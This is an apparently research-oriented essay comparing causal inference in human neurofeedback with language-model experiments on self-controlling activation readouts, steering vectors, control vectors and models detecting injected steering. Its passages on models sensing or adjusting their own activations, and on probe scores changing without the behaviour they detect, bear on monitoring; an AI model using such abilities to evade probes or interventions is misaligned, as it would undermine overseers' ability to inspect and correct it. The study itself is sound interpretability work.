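Kvamme and colleagues explain their positive conclusion with a textbook example. Ice cream sales and shark attacks rise and fall together because hot weather increases both, so banning ice cream would not prevent any attacks. Closing the car park at the beach would prevent some, because fewer people would come to swim. Parking affects attacks only indirectly, by changing the number of people at the beach, which affects attacks directly.

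They conclude that if neurofeedback changes both X and Y, and suitable control groups confirm that the effect is specific, X must be part of the "causal network" that produces Y. The result doesn't show whether X affects Y directly or indirectly. They recommend assuming by default that the effect is indirect.

This conclusion is modest, but it may still be too strong. Closing a car park does prevent attacks, so parking is a cause in the ordinary sense. But if Z is upstream of both X and Y, X could have no effect on Y at all, as in the second row of the table. Suppose a town pays its lifeguards a bonus whenever the car park is empty, and they earn it by closing the beach. The number of cars and the number of attacks both fall, but the change in cars has no effect on the attacks. The paper defines a correlation as spurious if it has no underlying causal relation, and a successful trial can't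 rule out a spurious correlation if participants can change X only by changing a shared cause of X and Y. The trial shows only that something that changes along with X, possibly X itself, affects Y.

Their muscle example fits this case better. They imagine a researcher who uses electrodes that measure muscle activity to train people with ADHD to relax their muscles. Symptoms improve about as much as after EEG neurofeedback. Real studies have reported similar results, but few people would conclude that overactive muscles cause ADHD. Kvamme and colleagues suggest that people relax their muscles by changing the brain circuits that control them, and that those circuits also affect the symptoms. The trial by Wang and colleagues suggests that neither kind of training may have a specific effect on symptoms, and that both groups may improve for the same general reasons.

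As Kvamme and colleagues acknowledge, a reliable treatment is useful to patients whichever signal is responsible. But identifying the right signal matters for improving the treatment, because a researcher who mistakes the trained signal for the cause may spend years on better ways to measure and train the wrong one.

### The dispute over alpha waves and attention

Each half of the brain processes the opposite side of the visual field. When people attend to something on their left without moving their eyes, alpha waves become weaker over the right side of the brain than over the left. Alpha might direct attention by suppressing input from the unattended side, or it might be a by-product of attention.

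Bagherzadeh, Baldauf and colleagues (2020), in *Alpha Synchrony and the Neurofeedback Control of Spatial Attention*, tried to settle this with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They trained ten people to make alpha stronger on the left side of the parietal cortex than on the right, and ten others to do the reverse. The measure was

asymmetry = (alpha on the trained side − alpha on the other side) / (sum of the two).

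Participants looked at a striped pattern in the centre of the screen and used "mental effort" to make it more visible. Its contrast rose with the asymmetry, which the computer updated every half second. An earlier study had told participants to attend to one side during training, so a shift in attention could have caused the change in alpha. Bagherzadeh and colleagues gave no such instruction.

Both groups learned within 100 trials. Neither showed a significant asymmetry in the first 25, but both had a large one in the intended direction by the last 25 (d = 1.45 and 1.44). During training, the researchers occasionally flashed a small dot on the left or right. The brain's response to a dot on the left was about two thirds larger in the group expected to favour the left, and the difference was reversed for dots on the right. Afterwards, 14 participants took a standard attention test. When no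 cue indicated where the target would appear, training had made them faster on the side they were expected to favour. Bagherzadeh and colleagues concluded that alpha plays a causal role in attention.

The opposite-direction design makes a general expectation of improvement an unlikely explanation. But the training also made faster gamma waves lopsided, in the reverse direction to alpha, so gamma could be the cause instead. Kvamme and colleagues later wrote that alpha was correlated with the response to the dots, but Bagherzadeh and colleagues report no significant correlation across the 20 participants (r = −0.19). They did find a significant correlation between the change in alpha and the later change in reaction times (r = −0.58, in 14 people).

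Gundlach and Forschack (2020), in a commentary published under the same title, proposed that shifts in attention caused the changes in alpha, rather than the reverse. Participants may have discovered that attending to one edge of the striped pattern made it clearer. Shifting attention in this way changes alpha so reliably that engineers use it to let people control computers. The larger response to dots on one side would then be a normal effect of attention.

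Bagherzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked for tiny eye movements, which tend to follow shifts of attention. Participants' gaze drifted towards the cued side in the attention test but did not drift significantly during neurofeedback. Gundlach and Forschack were not persuaded, because finding no significant drift in groups of seven or eight people is weak evidence that nobody shifted attention. A shift within the pattern would also have covered only about 3.4 degrees of the visual field, compared with 6.7 in the test, and might have produced smaller eye movements. They also noted that gaze showed no drift on the uncued trials of the attention test, yet Bagherzadeh and colleagues inferred a bias in attention on those trials from alpha and reaction times.

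Later work has weakened the eye-movement check further. *Alpha-Band Lateralization and Microsaccades Elicited by Exogenous Cues* (Balestrieri, Michel and Busch, 2024) found that neither alpha nor small eye movements tracked attention after a sudden cue that drew it automatically. Deliberate shifts of attention may work differently, so this doesn't show that the check failed in the neurofeedback study. Kvamme and colleagues also cite an experiment in which alpha changed only after other measures showed that attention had already moved, which is hard to explain if alpha causes the shift. *Distractor inhibition by alpha oscillations is controlled by an indirect mechanism* (2024) still describes alpha's role in selecting what we attend to as debated.

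### When the signal changes and the outcome does not

A failed trial does not rule X out as the cause. Kvamme and colleagues think that repeated failures can count against X, provided that participants do learn to change it and the statistical evidence favours no effect over a small one. The correlation that led researchers to X would then probably be spurious.

But they add that the training may also activate other regions that cancel the benefit. The third row of the table shows this case: X improves symptoms by 3 points per unit, and the activity that drives X worsens them by the same amount. Even partial cancellation could shrink an effect below what a small trial can detect.

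*Neurofeedback and attention modulate somatosensory alpha oscillations but not pain perception* (2025) trained people to change the balance of alpha between the two sides of the brain's touch areas while they received laser pulses to the left hand. They succeeded, but their pain did not change. Zhang and colleagues had used the same kind of pulse and found slightly less intense pain with real feedback. Alpha may have no effect on pain, and the ball on Zhang and colleagues' display may have reduced pain by creating expectations about it. Or alpha may have a small effect, which the effort of regulating it hid in the 2025 study. We can't tell from these two results which explanation is right. The 2025 result is easier for a clinician to interpret, because this way of training alpha did not relieve pain.

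### Training people who do not know the purpose

The strongest reply to the upstream objection comes from decoded neurofeedback, which trains a detailed pattern of activity within a region rather than the region's overall level. In a first session, participants look at pictures or perform a task in the scanner, and a computer learns which pattern of activity goes with, for example, a particular colour. In later sessions, they see no such picture and try to enlarge a disc, which grows as the pattern in that region comes to resemble the target. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* (2021) reports that participants know they are doing neurofeedback but not what the researchers are trying to change, or why.

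An effect specific to the trained target makes many upstream explanations less plausible. In an experiment by Koizumi and colleagues, participants first learned to fear two coloured circles that were paired with electric shocks. They then earned rewards whenever the pattern for one of the colours appeared in their visual cortex. Afterwards, their skin showed a weaker fear response to that colour but not to the other. Hope or relaxation should have reduced both responses. A cause upstream of the trained signal could explain the result only if it were also specific to one colour.

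*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016) had a similarly selective result. Participants trained patterns associated with high or low confidence, and their confidence in their judgments changed while their accuracy did not. The evidence from individual differences was less clear. For the first day of training (the main analysis used the second), success at producing the pattern correlated strongly with the change in confidence when the researchers pooled the two kinds of training (r = 0.70). The correlations within each kind were 0.45 and 0.01, and neither was significant, so much of the pooled correlation must have come from the difference between the two kinds.

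Researchers can also look for Z directly. They test how well activity in each small area of the brain predicts how closely the trained region matches its target from moment to moment. A region that drives the pattern should predict it. Kvamme and colleagues report that in the fear experiment almost no regions did, except areas that respond to reward. In a 2018 study by Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, other regions predicted the target pattern much less well during training than when participants actually saw the pictures.

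This second comparison is a weak test. A picture activates many visual areas at once, so we would expect those areas to predict one another better while participants are viewing one than during training, even if an upstream region still had some influence. In 2020 the same group found that decoded training aimed at fear depended on a network of regions, much as conventional neurofeedback does. The checks also miss any activity that fMRI can't detect, and researchers disagree about how unaware participants are. Kvamme and colleagues nevertheless consider this method the strongest available case for a specific causal link. Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues agree in *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (2024), though they repeat the objection about upstream activity.

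Newer analyses add to the evidence of network effects. In *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback*, Arab, Ghassami and colleagues combined five decoded neurofeedback experiments with 45 participants in total. They divided the brain into 116 regions and estimated how they influenced one another. Connections within a network that supports attention and goal-directed behaviour were stronger during training than in the first session, and participants with stronger connections earned better scores. The connections responsible for this result all involved the posterior cingulate or the neighbouring precuneus, even though the five experiments trained different patterns. Sitaram and colleagues describe a related result from conventional neurofeedback, in which frontal areas influenced a motor region differently in people who learned to regulate that region than in people who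 did not.

The analysis by Arab and colleagues infers these influences from recordings, without intervening on any of the regions, although its title includes the word "causal". Mehler and Kording (2018) cautioned neuroscientists about causal claims from connectivity measures of this general kind. Even a proven driver of X would be a confounder only if it also affected the outcome by a route that bypasses X. A network that helps people concentrate on any neurofeedback task could raise their scores without making them less afraid of one particular colour. Such a network is a greater worry in conventional trials, where concentration may itself change the outcome. The same worry applies to the study by Taylor and colleagues, who trained a connection of the posterior cingulate, because part of any change in that study might come from the work of regulating brain activity, whatever the target.

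### Supplying the change from outside

Brain stimulation avoids the upstream problem. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces a magnetic pulse that makes neurons beneath it fire. A strong enough pulse over the hand area of the motor cortex makes a finger twitch. Neither the twitch nor the participant's strategy or expectations can cause the pulse. Steering a language model resembles stimulation in this respect.

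In the earlier notation, an experimenter who adds an amount s to X, and changes nothing else, will change the outcome by bs. This measures the effect that neurofeedback can't isolate. In practice, though, the outcome changes by bs + e, where e covers everything else the stimulation does. The coil clicks loudly and taps the scalp, and both sensations can affect brain activity. The stimulation also spreads to connected regions, and its effect depends on what the brain is doing at the time. Bagherzadeh and colleagues add that stimulation can force neurons into more widespread or artificial rhythms than they would normally produce, which is one reason they chose neurofeedback.

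A suitable control can remove part of e. *Distinct and complementary mechanisms of oscillatory and aperiodic alpha activity* (2025) compared magnetic pulses delivered at each person's own alpha rhythm with irregularly timed pulses, which also click and tap. Rhythmic pulses increased alpha more, and the direction of people's attention became easier to read from their brain activity. The paper presents this as causal evidence. However, the rhythmic pulses also produced a smaller rise in power across many frequencies, and that signal too carried more information about attention. The experimenters controlled the coil but still had to work out which of the resulting changes mattered.

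Weak alternating currents applied through the scalp have given mixed results. van Schouwenburg, Zanto and Gazzaley (2017), in *Spatial Attention and the Effects of Frontoparietal Alpha Band Stimulation*, found that stimulation at alpha frequency changed a left–right bias in attention compared with sham. *No Differential Effects of Two Different Alpha-Band Electrical Stimulation Protocols* (2018) found no difference between two ways of applying them. Both protocols may have worked equally well, or neither may have worked.

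Kvamme and colleagues recommend combining methods that have different weaknesses. If alpha neurofeedback and magnetic stimulation both shifted attention in the same direction, a hidden mental strategy could explain the neurofeedback result and the click of the coil could explain the stimulation result, but neither could explain both. Someone who still denied that alpha affects attention would need a separate explanation for each result, or a single other cause that both methods changed.

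## Neurofeedback carried out on language models

A few teams have built an equivalent of neurofeedback for language models. They compute a score from a model's activations, show it to the model as text, and ask the model to raise or lower it. The model has to produce the change itself, whereas in steering, researchers change the activations from outside, as a magnetic pulse changes the activity of neurons. The model's weights stay frozen, so it can learn about the score only from the conversation so far. Human training, by contrast, may last for days, which gives the connections between neurons time to change.

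### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An and colleagues took 1,200 short descriptions of morally acceptable or unacceptable behaviour from the ETHICS dataset. They used half to choose directions in the activations and the other half to run the experiments. One direction came from a probe trained to tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked from most to least by how much the activations vary along them from one description to the next. Most of these components have no clear meaning.

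To score a sentence, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer over all its tokens and projected the average, h̄, onto the chosen direction w:

a = w · h̄.

Each sentence got label 1 if *a* was above the median and label 0 if it was below. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences, laid out as if the model had written them. The prompt described the label as "the score of the activation of your brain" but did not identify the direction used to compute it.

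In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to write a new sentence that imitated those with a given label. The implicit control task used the same instruction, but the researchers used a random sentence from the dataset as the reply. They then measured whether the model's activations on that sentence shifted towards the requested label. They also ran both control tasks with the labels swapped, so that they would not mistake a reaction to the digits 0 and 1 for control.

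Llama 3.1 8B reported and controlled the morality direction best, and it did better with early principal components than with late ones. Its reports were still much less accurate than those of a classifier with full access to the activations. Control was generally stronger in deeper layers and larger models, and Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push the morality readout beyond the values it reached without the instruction. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in early layers.

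The control was not very selective, which is also a problem with neurofeedback in people. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the targeted direction by the average effect across the principal components they tested. This ratio was above 1 for targets up to the 32nd component but below 1 for the 128th and 512th, where the prompt moved other directions more, on average, than its target. Even the early components usually moved less when prompts targeted them than when prompts targeted something else.

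The procedure also did not include the trial and error of a scanner session. The model made one attempt and received no score for it, and the labelled sentences were not really its own.

### Learning from the content of the sentences

Suppose the model has seen "Helping others in need is a kind act" with label 1 and several callous sentences with label 0. It can imitate label 1 by writing another kind sentence, whose words will move its activations along the morality direction. The model needs no information about its activations to do this. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) call this the trivial mechanism in *In-Context Neurofeedback* and contrast it with a metacognitive mechanism, in which the model uses information about its own activations to change them.

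The difference between the two depends on privileged access. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can use that fact but an observer who sees only the text cannot work it out. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes models that lacked such access to their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose each token, although they appeared able to report it. They were no better at judging the temperature used for their own text than for other models' text. A request for a "crazy" sentence often led them to report a high temperature even when it was low.

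In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) looked for the same problem in the reporting task. They shuffled the morality labels before training the probe, so its direction was unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. Llama 3.1's accuracy on labels from this direction fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. For the first principal component, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors for individual words, before any layer had processed them in context. Given as many examples as the model had seen, the classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

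The classifier's success shows that the text contained enough information to do the task, but not that the model used only the text. The result with shuffled labels could also have arisen because an arbitrary direction may capture little of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models struggle with such directions.

A model that fails to learn a task from examples in a prompt may still be able to learn it in another way. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts such as which of a layer's many specialised sub-networks had ranked highest for a given word. The text does not show this, and in one model a guess would be right one time in 256. The models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

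Aoki and colleagues argue that the implicit control task does not fully avoid the objection about content, even though the model does not choose the words. A model told to imitate kind sentences may prepare to write one, and its activations may still reflect that preparation when the researchers substitute a different sentence. The readout would then move without any change in the text, but the model would have inferred what to prepare from the content of the examples.

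### Repeating one sentence

Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples and told the model to give the same sentence in every reply. After each reply, the model saw only a score, which it had to maximise. Let p be the probability that a probe assigns to a property of the sentence, such as positive sentiment. In one condition the score was 100p, rounded down, and in another it was 100 minus that number. In a third it was a random number from 0 to 100. A model that learned to control the readout would raise p in the first condition and lower it in the second.

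For each of three properties (sentiment, moral acceptability and truth), the researchers ran 50 rounds with each of about 250 sentences. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models at five layers each. After every round, they asked the model to judge the sentence, for example as positive or negative, and kept this question out of the continuing conversation.

In the sentiment sessions at the middle layer, the readout rose in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Without comparison conditions, researchers might have mistaken this drift for successful training. When Aoki and colleagues compared the two opposite scoring rules at the final round, 45 of 120 tests showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Of these 45, 24 were among the 40 tests for sentiment and 8 were among the 40 for truth. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, and the larger Qwen3-32B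 for 6. All the effects were below 0.5 on Cohen's d or the equivalent measure for proportions. When the prompt revealed that the score came from a probe on the model's activations, the number of significant results fell slightly, to 38.

Some of these differences may not reflect control. If the probe assigns a sentence a probability of 0.8, the model receives a score of 80 under one rule and 20 under the other before it has changed anything. A conversation full of high scores might itself make the activations look more positive, because it is a record of success. The two conditions would then differ as expected, even if the model had learned nothing about what the score measured.

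Despite these small effects, a model's activations can change while the words it writes stay fixed. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, gave 25 models a neutral sentence to copy, such as one about finding a seat on a crowded bus, and told them to think about bread while copying it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) had introduced this kind of task, including versions that promised reward or punishment for thinking about the word. Every model could raise the readout for the named concept, and most could raise it in steps when told to think about the concept at an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4. Telling the models not to think about bread generally left the readout near its usual level, so the word's presence in the prompt does not explain the increase.

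These models received no score. Llama 3.1 8B did best overall on Kowalski and colleagues' measures, but it was one of the models that moved their readouts only slightly in response to feedback. Working out what to change from a series of numbers may therefore be harder than making the change.

### Letting another model write

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, set out three ways in which a model could move its own readout. It could learn from the conversation which sentences score well, which requires no access to its activations. It could choose sentences by using information about its activations. Or it could process a sentence differently, whoever wrote it. The researchers separated these explanations by changing who chose the words:

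| Who chooses the words | Learning which sentences score well | Choosing sentences through access to its own activations | Processing the sentence differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Another model | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| The researchers, who fix one sentence | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

The researchers use "subject" for the model whose activations produce the score and "writer" for the model that composes the sentences. They tested every combination of five models in these two roles. After a fixed opening sentence, the writer composed a sentence of 10 to 20 words. The researchers ran it through the subject, together with the conversation so far, and showed the writer the resulting score before it composed the next one. Each session lasted 20 turns. The researchers asked the writer for high scores in some sessions and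 low scores in others, and they matched each session with one in which random numbers replaced the scores.

The study used 42 readouts. Six were probes for sentiment, morality and truth. The researchers designed the other 36 to be hard to guess from the words, including some that measured how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. They rescaled every readout so that a typical sentence scored 50 and a range of 100 points covered nearly all ordinary sentences.

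Gemma 4 31B moved its own readouts by 24 points in the requested direction, compared with the sessions that used random scores. Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11 points, and the other three models stayed within one point of zero. To find out whether writing for oneself gave an advantage, Baldelli and colleagues first used the pairs of different models to estimate

expected effect = m + a + b,

where m is the average effect, a is how much better than average the writer is, and b is how much more easily than average the subject's readouts move. Suppose that m is 5 points and that a certain model has a = 4 as a writer and b = 2 as a subject. We would expect it to move its own readouts by 11 points. If it managed 15, the extra 4 points would suggest that it had used information about its own activations.

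No model did significantly better on itself than the sum of its skill as a writer and its responsiveness as a subject predicted. Gemma and Qwen3.5 also moved the other models' readouts about as much as their own. The test could have missed a small advantage, since only two of the five models moved their own readouts much and the method assumes that skill and responsiveness add up.

In the same sessions, Gemma and Qwen3.5, as subjects, read the instruction and the scores even when another model wrote the sentences. If they could control their readouts by processing sentences differently, this should have worked whichever model wrote them. But their readouts did not move when Mistral-Small-3.2 or OLMo-3.1 wrote the sentences. At least part of the 24 and 11 points must therefore have come from learning which sentences score well.

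Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence fixed and tested ten models over 30 turns. They subtracted the results with random scores and compared the readouts under instructions to maximise and to minimise. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 1.1. Gemma 4 31B managed only 0.4, and the other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The contrast with the 24 and 11 points is even greater than it looks, because those are shifts under one instruction and these are gaps between opposite instructions.

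In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted, mostly in the layer two thirds of the way through the network. In Gemma, it appeared only in the last turns and, by the end, only when the prompt described the readout. Most of the readouts have no obvious connection with success, so an encouraging run of high scores is a less likely explanation here than in the experiment by Aoki and colleagues. A few models seem able to adjust their activations slightly in response to feedback when the text stays the same.

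### Comparison with a yoked group

A model that writes for another model is like a participant given yoked feedback in one respect, because its score comes from the other model's activations rather than its own. Both designs therefore test whether it matters that the feedback comes from one's own internal signal.

In the cross-model design, the score does not depend directly on the writer's activations, but the writer can still raise it by choosing better sentences. A yoked participant cannot affect the display through either brain activity or choices. In a human version of the cross-model design, one person would lie in the scanner while a second person, guided by the first person's brain score, chose the pictures the first person saw. If the second person raised the score as much as people who chose pictures for themselves, a good choice of pictures would be enough to explain success.

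The designs also handle success differently. Yoking equalises it from the start, but writers see different scores depending on their skill, so Baldelli and colleagues adjust for this afterwards with the sum above. They also measure the change in the subject, while a yoked trial measures the brain activity and symptoms of the person who watched the replay.

The sessions with random scores are closer to ordinary sham feedback, since the model cannot influence the scores. But real scores are related from one turn to the next and random ones are not, so the sessions look different. Baldelli and colleagues considered replaying real scores instead. With a fixed sentence and no randomness in the model, replaying a session's own scores would reproduce that session. Replaying scores from a session with another sentence would have been a true yoked comparison, but they considered the choice of sentence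 arbitrary. Drawing the other sentence at random might have answered that concern.

The researchers also considered shuffling each session's own scores but rejected this because of the computation it would require. Comparing opposite instructions removes any effect of the random numbers that is the same under both, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it would not remove an effect that depends on the instruction.

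### When the readout moves and the answer does not

In the cross-model sessions, the subject's readout could change by many points even though the subject had written none of the new sentences, so the change in the text must have moved the readout. When a model writes its own text, the readout and the text also change together, and a researcher could easily conclude that the activations were driving the new behaviour.

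Fixing the sentence removes this ambiguity, but the output is then the same whatever happens in the activations, so even strong control of a readout cannot show that the readout affects what the model does. Training a model against a probe can also change the probe's score without changing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect.

Aoki and colleagues measured one kind of behaviour, the model's judgment of the fixed sentence. Across 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the readout moved significantly in the rewarded direction in 24 and the judgment in 21, but both did in only 12. We would expect about 8 if the two were unrelated, so any link between them appears weak. In four combinations, the judgment moved in the rewarded direction while the readout moved in the opposite one. Even where both moved as expected, the scores in the conversation could have influenced each separately.

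A model's failure to control a readout does not show that the readout is unimportant either. Few people can lower their blood pressure at will, yet it affects their risk of a stroke. Similarly, the late principal components that Ji-An and colleagues' models could hardly control may still affect what those models write. To find out, researchers have to change the activations directly and let the model answer freely.

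## What serves as a sham when a model is steered

When researchers steer a model by changing its activations directly, they know the activations changed, but they still need a control to compare the result with. Neurofeedback trials use sham feedback because participants hope to improve, make an effort, and may get better anyway. Steering a language model avoids most of these problems but introduces a different one.

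### Which premises carry over

A depressed patient may recover between the first scan and the last, and a child may do better on a test the second time. These changes can't happen in a steered model, because its weights stay frozen and every run starts from the same prompt. Researchers don't need random assignment, since they can run each prompt both with and without the vector. The only remaining randomness is in choosing each token. They can remove it by always taking the most probable token, or reduce it by using the same random seeds in every condition and averaging over many runs. Matching the seeds doesn't cancel the noise completely, because two stories that differ in one early word may soon have little in common.

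The sham also mostly doesn't need to control for expectation. The prompt is identical in both conditions and usually doesn't mention steering, so the text gives the model no reason to expect an effect. Nor does the sham need to match effort, because the model isn't trying to change its own activations.

What remains is generic disturbance. The later layers receive activations unlike those they met in training, and almost any sufficiently long vector could make the answers shorter, vaguer or less coherent. If the researchers are counting refusals or compliments, they could mistake this damage for an effect of the concept. In the additive scheme used for sham feedback, a disturbance term D replaces expectation and natural change:

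change with the steering vector = S + D

change with a control vector = D′

difference = S + (D − D′).

S is the specific effect of the vector's direction. The difference equals S only if the control vector disturbs the model as much as the steering vector does.

The size of the disturbance varies between experiments. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered Gemma 2 9B towards explaining things by analogy. The steering vector raised a combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that random vectors changed scores on a four-point scale by only about 0.007. But random vectors can have a considerable effect, as in the story-writing experiment below, so researchers have to measure the disturbance for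 each model, steering strength and outcome.

### Models that detect the vector

Some models can occasionally tell that someone has altered their activations. This would resemble unblinding in a clinical trial.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers told Claude models that they might inject a "thought" into the models' activations, then asked whether the models detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

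Random vectors were much harder to detect than concept vectors. Opus 4.1 reported none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 in 100. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best for concept vectors. A random vector of equal length is therefore a sham poorly matched in detectability, because the model could detect the steering vector in a fifth of trials and the control in almost none. Sign-reversed concept vectors are a closer match, because the model reported them about as often as the originals.

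Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that fits this account. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress other features that promote the answer "no".

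A model with only this information would be like a patient who knows they have had some treatment but not what it should do. This threatens an experiment less than ordinary unblinding does, because a placebo effect requires some idea of the expected result.

Some reports of injected thoughts may reflect a general tendency to say yes rather than detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the injected vectors raised the probability of "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model passed simple checks of this kind, but at one setting it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

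Detection could bias a steering experiment only if it happened without prompting and changed the outcome. Unprompted detection seems rare. When researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept. Most steering experiments don't ask such a question.

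Detection may not help a model resist, either. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to detect steering vectors, with a success rate of up to 95.5% on concepts absent from their training. These models became 4 to 25 percentage points easier to steer on a test of factual questions. The fine-tuning could have made them easier to steer for reasons unrelated to detection, so this is only moderate evidence that detection doesn't help a model resist. McKenzie and colleagues did observe steered models correcting themselves and returning to their task, though rarely.

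Detection could become a larger problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing a direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Ordinary models may therefore be able to detect more than they report.

### Four control vectors

Researchers can choose among several control directions, and each excludes a different explanation:

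| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size would have the same effect | Whether any meaningful vector would have it |
| Same vector, opposite sign | Damage that moves the outcome the same way under both signs | Which property of the vector matters |
| Vector for an unrelated concept | Any vector for something the model represents would have the same effect | Whether the concept is really unrelated |
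| Vector built from shuffled labels | The example texts and the method produce the effect whatever the labels | Whether the labels track the intended property |

Researchers make a random direction by drawing every entry of a vector at random and rescaling the result to the length of the steering vector. If the vector has d entries, its squared cosines with d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, which makes a typical cosine about 1/64, so the random vector moves the activations along any given feature by only about 1.6% of its own length. It can therefore disturb the model without affecting much that the model represents.

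Vectors for real behaviours affect other behaviours far more than random vectors do. Ong and colleagues built vectors for 67 behaviours in three models and measured how steering towards one behaviour affected the others. A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points, about thirty times the effect of a random vector. A single pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects.

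If a "friendship" vector makes a model mention friends more often, it may only have made the answers longer and more detailed, in which case a vector for thoroughness would have worked too. Comparing it with a random vector would be unlikely to reveal this, but comparing it with an unrelated concept's vector could. Researchers should try several such vectors, since it is hard to know in advance which concepts are unrelated. On Gemma 3 4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The angle between two vectors predicted such effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of their variation.

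Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, build this kind of control into the outcome by pairing concepts, such as Paris with Tokyo. They measure

log p(Paris words) − log p(Tokyo words).

The Paris vector should raise this number, the Tokyo vector should lower it, and random vectors should not raise it. General damage can't easily explain such a result, because it would have to favour Paris in one case and Tokyo in the other. Neurofeedback trials that train two groups in opposite directions rely on the same reasoning.

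Reversing the sign of a single vector also separates a specific effect from damage, under two assumptions. If the specific effect reverses exactly and the disturbance stays the same, then

change with +v = S + D

change with −v = −S + D.

Half the difference between the changes from adding and subtracting the vector is S, the specific effect, and half their sum is D, the disturbance. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, the average wager rose whether the vector was added or subtracted, which is what disturbance or noise would produce. Xu found that subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that invite analogies lowered the analogies' rated quality from 3.22 to 2.41, as a specific effect should.

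But a real effect need not reverse when the vector's sign is flipped. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested injecting the difference between the vectors of two concepts that Gemma detected easily. In 23.3% of 1,000 such pairs, the model reported an injection whichever vector the researchers subtracted from the other. An outcome that depends on how far the activations have moved can occur with either sign, so a failure to reverse does not prove that the vector only did damage.

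For a shuffled-label control, researchers keep the example texts but assign the labels "with the behaviour" and "without it" at random, then recompute the difference between the averages. The new vector comes from the same texts, layer and arithmetic, so it tends to point in directions along which the model's activations vary, which a random vector does not. It is also much shorter, because most of the differences cancel, so researchers must rescale it. A shuffle seldom divides the examples evenly, so a little of the original direction usually remains, and rescaling magnifies it, which makes the control harder for the original vector to outperform.

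In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked their probes against probes trained on shuffled labels. They gave models long sequences of letters from a random process with hidden states, and trained probes to read the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. The best probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation, while probes trained on shuffled probabilities explained almost none.

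They then intervened on the activations that the probes had identified. Substituting the correct probabilities left the model's predictions about as good as before, while substituting an unrelated but possible set made them substantially worse. This second intervention resembles yoked feedback, because it supplies a plausible value that doesn't belong to the current case. It is a stricter comparison than random noise, which might worsen predictions simply because it is unlike anything the model normally computes.

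### A random vector that changed the stories

A control can have a large enough effect to change how an experiment is interpreted. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked OLMo-3.1-32B to "write a long story" and had another language model list the main events and label them. An event could have several labels, and it was labeled social if it changed a relationship or the social structure, for example by starting an alliance or a conflict. The researchers had already trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the next event would be social, and they used the probe's direction as the steering vector.

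They added the vector at layer 27, from the last token of the prompt to the end of the story. At strength 16, its length was 16 times the standard deviation of the model's normal activations along that direction. The control was a single random vector of equal length, perpendicular to the steering vector. The team wrote 100 stories in each condition with matching random seeds and averaged the share of social events per story. The differences are in percentage points:

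| Condition | Share of social events | Difference from no steering | Difference from random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.46% | – | +6.58 |
| Random vector | 32.89% | −6.58 | – |
| Steering up | 56.59% | +17.13 | +23.70 |
| Steering down | 15.10% | −24.36 | −17.78 |

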